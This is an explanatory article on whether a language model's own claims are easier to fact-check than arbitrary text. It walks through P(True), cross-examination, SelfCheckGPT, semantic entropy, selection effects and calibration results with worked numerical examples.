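# Is checking a model's own claims easier than fact-checking arbitrary text?

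## The two tasks and what "easier" could mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. This procedure doesn't guarantee that a sentence is true, and false sentences, which researchers call hallucinations, are as fluent as true ones.

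*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides methods for detecting hallucinations into two families. Fact-checking compares a statement with trusted sources and works on text by anyone. Uncertainty estimation looks for signs of uncertainty in the model itself. This seems to offer a shortcut, though mainly for text that an available model has just produced. People therefore commonly expect a model's own claims to be easier to check than arbitrary text. Arbitrary text here means text from any source, human or machine, whose author and purpose the checker may not know.

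### One claim in two settings

Take an invented claim: "The Varnholm lighthouse opened in 1887." It is an atomic claim, since it states a single fact.

Suppose first that a user asked a language model when the Varnholm lighthouse opened, and the model answered 1887. The model is the generator of the claim. Whoever checks the answer knows the question, and so knows that 1887 refers to the lighthouse and not to the museum that now occupies it. A checker with full access to the model can also see the probabilities the model gave to "1887" and to alternatives such as "1878". It can ask the model the same question twenty more times and count how often the model answers 1887. It can also read the hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes at each layer while it processes text.

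Now suppose the same sentence appears on a web page with no author or date. The checker doesn't know what question it answered, if any. The writer may have copied the year from a harbour register or made it up, and the sentence would look the same either way. The checker can still run it through a language model and collect token probabilities and hidden states, but these reflect how that model processes the sentence and don't show how sure the writer was.

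Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, built a benchmark around this setting. They require a truthfulness score that depends only on the text of the claim, and they contrast the task with measuring a model's confidence in its own output. They left out methods that rely on repeated samples, because those methods need the original prompt, and they point out that several methods based on attention weights need both the prompt and the full answer. They also filtered out claims that make no sense on their own, such as "It opened in 1887", which can't be checked without the sentence before it. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) also allows for statements that come from a person or from a model "that we no longer have access to".

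| Evidence | Developer checking its own model's answer | Customer of a closed model | Anyone checking the anonymous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token probabilities from the moment of writing | Yes | Often no | No; only those of a model reading the sentence |
| Repeated answers | Yes | Yes, at the price of more requests | Only after someone invents a question |
| Hidden states from the moment of writing | Yes | No | No; only those of a model reading the sentence |
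| Intended meaning | Usually clear from the question | Usually clear from the question | Sometimes unclear |

The middle column matters because most people who use the strongest models are customers, and the companies run those models on their own machines. Researchers distinguish black-box access (text in, text out), grey-box access (some internal numbers as well) and white-box access (everything), but they draw the lines differently. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, count hidden states as white-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes limited access to them under grey-box.

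Whatever the label, customers currently get little access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave out requests for them whenever the model reasons before answering, and customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for running software written for OpenAI's models on Claude. This interface always leaves the field for token probabilities empty and returns one answer per request, so twenty samples take twenty requests. Google appears to have gone back and forth. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for the Gemini models, but J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while the older 2.5 Flash still does. For many customers,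 then, "checking from the inside" means asking the model how sure it is and asking the question again.

### The argument for an asymmetry

The case for expecting own claims to be easier has four steps, and different authors supply them.

1. Judging an answer takes less than producing one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, appeal to "the intuitive sense that verification is often easier than generation". Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give reasons why this might hold for facts in particular. People recognise a name in a list more easily than they recall it, and a yes-or-no verdict is a choice among very few tokens, while an answer is a whole sequence in which each step can go wrong.
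2. A model that is wrong is usually also unsure. The 2023 survey calls this link between hallucination and uncertainty the "foundational premise" of uncertainty-based detection.
3. The uncertainty leaves a measurable trace. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, argue this outright: the information about whether a passage is a hallucination is "encapsulated in the model output itself".
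4. A stranger's sentence carries no such trace. The checker has to look for documents, which may be missing, out of date or beside the point, and then judge whether they bear the claim out.

Fadeeva and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument, and their method shows how access to a model's probabilities as it writes can help. Suppose that after "The Varnholm lighthouse opened in" the model gave 0.40 to "1887", 0.10 to "1878" and 0.50 to "spring". The raw probability of "1887" is low partly because half the probability went to "spring", which doesn't contradict "1887" and is just another detail the sentence could have given first. Their score, claim-conditioned probability, uses a second model to sort the alternatives into those that agree with the original wording, those that contradict it and those that do neither. It then divides the probability of the agreeing words by that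 of the agreeing and contradicting words together, which gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80 here. They tested the method on biographies by seven models in four languages, and in a human evaluation the resulting pipeline was competitive with a tool that consults outside sources. They argue for internal signals over retrieval for checking model-written text, but they do not compare model-written text with anyone else's.

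The first step is somewhat doubtful because it compares checking with answering, a comparison that applies as much to a stranger's claim as to the model's own. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models consistently became able to verify a fact before they could produce it. This is good evidence for a gap between verifying and generating, but it gives no reason to think the gap is wider when the candidate answer is the model's own.

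The third step is also limited because, as Kadavath and colleagues mention in a footnote, language models typically have no explicit way to tell tokens they wrote from tokens someone else supplied. If a user pastes the lighthouse answer into a new conversation and asks whether it is true, nothing marks it as the model's own. Any advantage of authorship has to come from signals someone recorded when the model wrote the answer, or from the model's ability to answer the same question again.

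### Shared mistakes

Suppose the lighthouse opened in 1878, but the model learned 1887 from a guidebook that swapped two digits. When asked whether 1887 is right, the model draws on the same guidebook, and it gives 1887 again in twenty further samples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay on the reliability of AI, make the general objection that such checks measure a model's internal states and not whether its output is true, so an error that training has consistently encoded appears in every sample.

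*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models accept their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Six fairly small open models answered questions from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones. When a model had to solve a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0 percent of cases.

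The same team then had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, with the source hidden. Some models accept nearly everything, and some produce errors that fool every model. After the team adjusted for both, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own.

These figures probably overstate the problem for written facts. A model that misreads a scan tends to misread it again, and in a side analysis the team found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. The ownership effect is harder to dismiss, because the design compares wrong answers with other wrong answers and all six models show the effect.

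A checker can catch some false claims with the knowledge it already has. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) separates falsehoods that are easy to catch, because they break the rules of arithmetic or conflict with a source the text cites, from those that take about as much expertise to catch as getting the answer right. An opening date such as "1887" belongs to the second group, because a checker without documents can't work out the right year and needs to have it stored.

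### Which falsehoods reach the checker

The other main doubt is about selection. A model produces wrong answers because it gave them a high probability, so they are not a random sample of all wrong answers.

In an invented example, the model is asked what year the lighthouse opened. It gives a probability of 0.5 to 1887 (wrong), 0.3 to 1878 (right) and 0.02 to each of ten other years (all wrong). The checker flags any answer to which the model gives less than 0.2. The model answers 1887, and the wrong answer passes. A stranger writes that the lighthouse opened in 1921, one of the ten unlikely years, and the checker flags it.

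If the model samples in proportion to these probabilities, it is wrong 70 percent of the time on this question, and 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 percent, of its wrong answers pass the check. If it always gives its most probable answer, all of its wrong answers pass. A stranger who picks one of the eleven wrong years at random passes 1 time in 11, or about 9 percent. The checker has the same knowledge of lighthouses in each case, so the rates differ only because the stranger's errors are easier to catch.

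Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own samples "may lie close to the model's own decision boundary", whereas options from a third party may be easier to classify. They report two signs of this. When a model received no worked examples, the probability it gave to its own answer being true, which they call P(True), was typically near 50 percent. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the point with two wrong answers for the capital of France, noting that a model can reject "Banana" far more easily than "London".

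So the effect may have less to do with authorship than with how plausible the error is. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, suggests the same. Its three judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all identified errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini caught errors least often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's, so Gemini's result need not reflect blindness to its own mistakes. Mathematics is not factual recall, but in both, a comparison of own and others' claims has to account for differences in difficulty, as Jin and colleagues did with their adjustment.

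The selection effect also has limits, because people repeat errors that sound right rather than picking years at random, and a popular error is likely to be in the training data. If the model got "1887" from the guidebook, some of the guidebook's readers did too, and when one of them writes it on a web page, that sentence passes the 0.2 threshold just as the model's own answer did.

Outdated facts can reverse the effect, making false claims in other people's text harder for a model to catch than its own. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a fact and then on a changed version of it. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they still accepted both. Such a model would accept the outdated answer from an old web page, although it would no longer write that answer itself.

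### Three comparisons

"Is it easier?" runs together at least three questions, and an experiment that settles one of them can leave the others open.

One comparison tests the same checker on its own claims and on those of others. Because the claims differ, how they are selected matters a great deal. A difference in scores may only reflect that the false claims in one set were more obvious.

Another comparison has the generator and an outsider both judge the generator's answers. If the generator does better, it has some information that the outsider lacks. This is the cleanest test of whether writing a claim helps in checking it. But it doesn't show how well either would check web pages, because every claim comes from the generator.

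The remaining comparison is between signals from inside the model (stated confidence, token probabilities, repeated samples, hidden states) and retrieved documents as evidence about the same claims. Inside signals could be better evidence even if the model has no special insight into itself, for instance where the documents are poor, and an encyclopedia could be better evidence even if the model has a good deal of insight.

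The popular expectation assumes that the generator can learn something about its own answers that outsiders cannot, that this information is more useful than the documents a search would find, and that selection does not cancel the gain.

### Accuracy and cost

Easier can also mean faster. Vazhentsev and colleagues put the delay from retrieval at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. Their own detector, which uses hidden states, needed about one twentieth of the computing time of a check that first gave a model five search snippets. A company that wants to screen every sentence of every answer may choose the faster check for that reason, even if it misses more errors.

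Signals from inside the model differ in how much computation they need. Token probabilities are produced along with the answer and need no extra run, but not everyone can access them. Asking the model to judge its answer takes a second run, and resampling takes one run per sample. The extra runs do not always add much. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a second-pass self-check could improve considerably on one simple baseline, the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, but much of that benefit disappeared against the summed likelihood, which also needs only the first pass.

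### Reading the scores

Most of the experiments report AUROC, the chance that a checker ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a checker scores six claims for suspicion. The two false ones get 0.9 and 0.2, and the four true ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. There are eight ways to pair a false claim with a true one. The false claim at 0.9 scores higher than all four true ones, and the false claim at 0.2 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

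The measure depends on the claims as well as the checker. Suppose the checker in the lighthouse example ranks answers by the probability the model gives them, with the true year at 0.3. The model's own sampled errors have a total probability of 0.7, and only the unlikely years, which account for 0.2 of that, rank below the true year. The AUROC is therefore about 0.29. For the random stranger's errors, the AUROC is 10/11, or about 0.91. The first figure is worse than guessing because the example has only one question and the model is badly mistaken on it. The contrast would be milder over a realistic mixture of questions.

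Published differences are often much smaller than that. Li and colleagues started with what they could get from two open models without looking inside (the answer text, token scores, repeated samples and the prompt), then added hidden states. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on recalling cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement, since the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one model. Still, a checker with token scores and samples would have done almost as well without hidden states on these two tasks.

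AUROC depends only on the order in which a checker ranks claims. Calibration measures whether its probabilities match how often claims are true. Of the claims to which it assigns an 80 percent chance of being true, about 80 percent should be true. Halving every suspicion score in the example of six claims would leave the AUROC at 0.75 but change the calibration. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* describes self-checks that may help decide which answers to withhold, even though their probability estimates are poor.

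Finally, a checker that has to act needs a threshold. Its false positive rate is then the share of negative cases that it wrongly calls positive, but authors define "positive" differently. Suppose the checker flags every claim with a suspicion above 0.5. If "positive" means a claim flagged as false, the checker wrongly flags one of the four true claims, and the rate is 25 percent. If "positive" means an answer accepted as correct, it wrongly accepts one of the two false claims, and the rate is 50 percent. Jin and colleagues use the second definition, so their 71.0 percent is the share of wrong answers that were accepted.

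## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

The most direct inside check is to show a model its own answer and ask whether that answer is true. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this on four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants.

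### The P(True) procedure

The researchers first sampled the model's answer to a question at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gave it. They then put the question and answer into a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". If the model answers that the Varnholm lighthouse opened in 1887 and then gives "(A)" a probability of 0.7, P(True) for that answer is 0.7.

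The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (guessing a missing word in a story), GSM8k (school math word problems), HumanEval (short programs) and a set of arithmetic problems. Only TriviaQA is mainly a test of factual recall.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried the true-or-false format on answers that people had written. They took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and showed the models either the correct option or a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence for probabilities near 0 and 1.

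The models' own answers were harder to judge. With one all-purpose prompt, the largest model's P(True) clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, but almost all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. Adding twenty judged examples from the same test improved calibration much more than AUROC, which makes sense if the model mainly learns from the examples how often answers of this kind are right. Good calibration therefore depended on having answers that somebody had already checked. A developer can prepare these for trivia questions, but preparing checked examples for stray sentences of unknown origin is much harder.

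Judgement improved further when the model saw several of its own samples first. For example, if asked five times for the third president of the United States, it might answer James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then reads all five answers and judges whether James Monroe is correct. This helped a lot on short answers and less on programs and word problems. The list shows the model the right answer and how much its answers vary, unless all five samples repeat the same mistake.

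The researchers summarized the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Combining twenty examples with the five samples gave the best score on every test. P(True) was also useful for filtering answers. Those with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and this gain grew with model size.

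### Whose answers are hard to judge?

Kadavath and colleagues based their suggestion that a model's own samples lie near its "decision boundary" on a loose comparison. The human-written options came from multiple-choice tests, while the model's samples answered trivia, arithmetic and coding questions, so the questions differed as well as who wrote the answers. The wrong human-written options were also random picks from a list, and people's sincere mistakes may be harder to spot. The researchers mention that the model may instead be overconfident about its own samples.

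In a more controlled experiment, they had models of each size judge their own answers and those of models of other sizes, and computed the AUROC for each pairing. Judges of every size did better on smaller models' answers. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, including on their own answers.

If smaller models' answers are always easier to judge, then a model's own answers are the hardest to judge for the largest model and the easiest for the smallest. The strength of the model that wrote the answer can therefore explain the pattern, but whether the judge wrote it can't. In the researchers' prompt, for example, the question is 33 × 849, which is 28,017, and the sample answers include 28,347 and 1,490. A judge can reject 1,490 from its size alone but has to do the multiplication to reject 28,347. Weaker models presumably make more mistakes like 1,490.

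This still counts against the idea that a model's own claims are easier to check in practice. A strong model that checks a mix of its own answers and weaker models' answers will tend to judge its own less accurately. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model would do any better on equally plausible errors by someone else, because testing that would require a second writer of about the same ability.

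Kadavath and colleagues had such a pair for a related test. Models A and B had the same design, 12 billion parameters each and roughly equal ability, but were trained on different collections of text. The researchers trained each model to predict, from a trivia question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. They then compared these predictions on the questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B. A's predictions averaged 46.3 percent on its own questions and 40.8 percent on B's. B's averaged 47.7 percent on its own questions and 40.9 percent on A's.

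So each model had learned something specific to itself, but the gap was only about six percentage points, on questions selected because the models differed. In a further test, the researchers trained both models to predict B's successes, and B did better, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846 for A. But when they trained both to predict A's successes, the two tied at 0.863. If inside knowledge gave a model a large advantage, A should have done better than B at predicting A's successes.

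### Cross-examination

P(True) uses a single question, while *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses a series of questions modeled on cross-examination in court. One model, the examiner, reads a claim and writes questions about it, and the model that made the claim answers them. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it judges the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked directly who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

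Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, examine its own claims and those of LLaMA-7B, a much weaker model. Both sets of claims drew on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. The figures below are for the version that examines each claim three times and takes a majority vote. "Rejected" means flagged as false. The last two columns are approximate and are calculated from the precision, recall and share of correct claims that the researchers report.

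| Dataset | ChatGPT's wrong claims rejected | LLaMA's wrong claims rejected | ChatGPT's correct claims rejected | LLaMA's correct claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 75.8% | 73.9% | 3% | 13% |
| TriviaQA | 80.8% | 76.8% | 4% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 76.1% | 74.2% | 14% | 28% |
| PopQA | 84.0% | 77.4% | 15% | 31% |

Here ChatGPT did better on its own claims than on a weaker model's, the reverse of the pattern with P(True). This is probably because the examiner relies on answers from the witness, the model that made the claim. When ChatGPT examines LLaMA, LLaMA may well get related facts wrong even if its original claim is right. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations in which ChatGPT or GPT-3 questioned itself. In 45 percent of the cases where the examiner rejected a correct claim, the witness had given a wrong answer during questioning. The table therefore compares the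 models as witnesses as much as it compares them as authors, and the claims differ too.

In another test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to produce false answers on purpose, such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica." As examiner, ChatGPT rejected between 87.1 and 98.6 percent of these, depending on the dataset, but only 75.8 to 84.0 percent of the errors it had made unintentionally. GPT-3 showed the same gap on three of the four datasets. This is better evidence for the selection effect than the experiment with model sizes, because the same model wrote both sets of false answers.

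Cross-examination did far better than asking "Are you sure?", which caught only 18 to 36 percent of ChatGPT's wrong claims. It takes more questions, six or seven in an average examination. In about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the witness had backed it up with other false answers. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a set of wrong facts that agree with one another.

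### What post-training does to confidence

Most people now use models that have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for outputs that people or automatic graders prefer (reinforcement learning). Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might not work as well on these models.

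They tested one model trained on human ratings and found it badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, a probability of 95 percent becomes about 76 percent. The correction requires access to the probabilities, and it doesn't change the ranking of true-or-false judgements.

One such setting is unlikely to suit today's models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured expected calibration error, which groups judgements by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For P(True), the error was higher after post-training in all six models, but by very different amounts.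 It rose from 0.03 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.02 to 0.65 in Gemma 3 4B. The models had to judge all four options of each question, three of them wrong, so a model that called everything true with full confidence would score 0.75, not far above the post-trained Gemma.

Asking a model to state a percentage worked less well than P(True). Averaged over the six models, the error rose with post-training from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages and from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True). This matters most to customers of closed models, who can often get only the stated percentage.

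The type of post-training seems to make a large difference to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on the same data in different ways. Calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The data included practice at judging answers, so the first figure is for a model trained on this very task. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average confidence of a somewhat larger Qwen model from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy and overconfidence both increased.

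Part of the reason may be how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. The model may still have better information than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in hidden states that is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states.

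### Stated confidence in current models

The confidence that small assistants state in their own answers is close to useless. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

The best large models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability. A quarter of the questions asked for a specific word in a well-known text, and another quarter were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. The rest tested mathematics and spatial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.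 Guessing at random and reporting 25 percent confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

Gemini's score shows that it can, to some extent, tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. It answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly, and if it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time, it would have had a worse Brier score of about 0.143. But the set mixes easy sums with questions nobody could answer from memory, so a model can improve its score a lot just by distinguishing the two kinds, which is easier than telling a true date from a plausible false one.

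Models are less well calibrated on difficult questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, which its organisers accepted only if several leading models got them wrong. That favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, which was well calibrated on the other test, answers 34 percent correctly here and has a calibration error of 46 percent, on a version of the measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The most accurate model on the leaderboard in late November 2026 scored about 55 percent, with a calibration error of 39 percent. Models have clearly improved since the test first appeared, when they typically got under 10 percent right with calibration errors above 80 percent.

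Some of that progress may not reflect self-knowledge. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, investigated why OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34 when its predecessor o1 had 83. They replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers and got 36, which was not significantly worse. o3 spread its confidence almost evenly from 0 to 100, and on a test where most answers are wrong, lower confidence reduces the error even if it is no lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The error also depended on the wording of the request. On easy mathematics problems, o3 was underconfident, with an error of 24, and asking it to explain its confidence cut this to 9.

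Models can also be poorly calibrated when they judge claims they didn't write. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of about 24 percentage points. The claims and the measures differ too much to compare this figure with those above.

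A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. When it doesn't answer correctly, it mostly abstains and gives a wrong answer only 11 percent of the time. These figures imply that it gets about 59 percent of all questions right and 5 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more right, at 68 percent, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets 22 percent wrong. Roughly one in four of its definite answers is false, compared with one in 14 for Gemini.

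If a model abstains when it doubts an answer, its remaining errors are mostly ones it was confident about. Asking it afterwards whether its answers are true is therefore unlikely to catch many of these errors.

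## Asking the question again and comparing the answers

A customer who gets only text from a model can still ask it the same question several times. If the model learned when the Varnholm lighthouse opened, it should give the same year each time, but if it is guessing, the year should vary. In 2023, researchers at Cambridge developed SelfCheckGPT and researchers at Oxford developed semantic entropy, two methods based on this idea. Most later work on resampling builds on them.

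### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, most of them people. For each subject they generated one main passage at temperature 0, which removes the randomness, and 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. They compared every sentence of the main passage with the 20 other passages.

They tried five ways of comparing. In the most accurate one, a language model reads a sentence and one of the 20 passages and answers whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average over all 20 is the suspicion score. If 15 of the passages don't support a sentence about someone's birthplace, it scores 0.75. Another method, which needs much less computation, finds the word in the sentence that appears least often in the samples, because a name that appears in only one passage out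 of 20 is probably made up.

Human annotators found something inaccurate in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when a method catches most false sentences and flags few true ones. Random guessing would score 73 out of 100 here, matching the percentage of false sentences. A harder test counted only seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented. The rows for token probabilities show the best result among four ways of using them.

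| Evidence | Any inaccuracy | Serious errors only | Correlation with human ratings of whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | none |
| Token probabilities from another model, LLaMA-30B | 80.9 | 39.0 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 87.5 | 38.9 | 0.58 |
| 20 more passages by GPT-3 | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |
| A paragraph from the real Wikipedia article | 93.6 | 65.3 | 0.86 |

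Resampling clearly did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities, and it needs only text. When LLaMA-30B read GPT-3's passages, its probabilities agreed much less with the human ratings than GPT-3's did. Manakul and colleagues think this is because models phrase things differently, so an ordinary word can get a low probability from a model that would have put the sentence another way. However, LLaMA did as well as GPT-3 on serious errors, so GPT-3's advantage in checking its own text is less clear than the last column suggests.

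Checking against the Wikipedia paragraph did best on every measure, and by a wide margin on serious errors. The researchers gave the checker the right paragraph, so the test didn't include finding it. They also tried different models for comparing the samples. With four samples per passage, ChatGPT's comparisons correlated slightly better with the human ratings than GPT-3's own did (0.76 against 0.73). The samples have to come from the model that wrote the claim, but any capable model can compare them.

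### Semantic entropy

Two answers can agree even when they are worded differently, such as "It opened in 1887" and "The opening year was 1887." *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) dealt with this in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A small model trained to recognise entailment reads them in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
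3. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

The original version calculates p(c) from token probabilities. A later version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group instead, so it also works with closed models.

Suppose a model answers the lighthouse question ten times, giving 1887 six times, 1878 three times and 1921 once. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, about 2.30, which occurs when all ten answers have different meanings.

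Now suppose all ten answers give 1887, each in different words, but the lighthouse opened in 1878. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, so in the example's case with three groups, the right answer, 1878, is as suspect as the wrong ones. SelfCheckGPT instead scores each claim. Compared with those ten answers, 1887 would score 0.4, 1878 would score 0.7 and 1921 would score 0.9.

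Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per question. On TriviaQA, the samples fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model could read a passage about the subject.

A larger study in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), made the method widely known. The study compared semantic entropy with other methods on six open models and five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states.

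These averages include all wrong answers, but Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The researchers say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. They infer from the method's strong results that confabulations were one of the main kinds of error in the models of the time.

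Grouping can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Claims that come without their question

Resampling requires the prompt that produced a sentence, and a sentence of unknown origin comes without one. However, Farquhar and colleagues developed a version for long texts that generates questions from the claims themselves.

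The researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Generating each sentence again didn't work, because the new sentence might be about the person's family when the old one was about their career. For each claim, a model instead wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, giving 18 new answers per claim. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy over the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged the results across the six questions. This did better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

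Resampling depends somewhat on where a claim came from, although it seems to work for anyone's text. When GPT-4 answered the questions, its prompt contained the user's original request and the text written so far, neither of which is available for an anonymous sentence. The researchers also say that badly aimed questions were the main source of errors, and the model that wrote those questions had access to the preceding text.

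Suppose a checker doesn't use this context. It takes a stranger's sentence, "The Varnholm lighthouse opened in 1921", when the true year is 1878. It turns the sentence into a question and asks a model that question three times. The entropy over the three answers and the original claim depends on what the model knows.

| The model's three answers | Groups, with the claim included | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
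| 1921, 1921, 1921 | All four agree | 0 |
| 1878, 1878, 1878 | Three against one | 0.56 |
| 1878, 1887, 1921 | Two, one and one | 1.04 |

The false claim looks less suspect when the model consistently gives the right year than when its answers vary. Sampling more answers makes this worse. With 20 answers of 1878 and the single claim of 1921, the entropy drops to 0.19.

Measuring only whether a model's new answers agree with one another can miss that they all contradict the claim being checked. This rarely happens when the model checks its own claim, because the claim is itself one of the answers the model tends to give. If the other answers agree with one another, they usually agree with the claim too. It can happen more easily with a claim someone else wrote. A variant in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) has the same problem when used on other people's text. It sorts 25 new responses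 by whether they support, contradict or leave open the claim, then takes the entropy of that split. A claim that all 25 contradict scores 0, the same as a claim that all 25 support.

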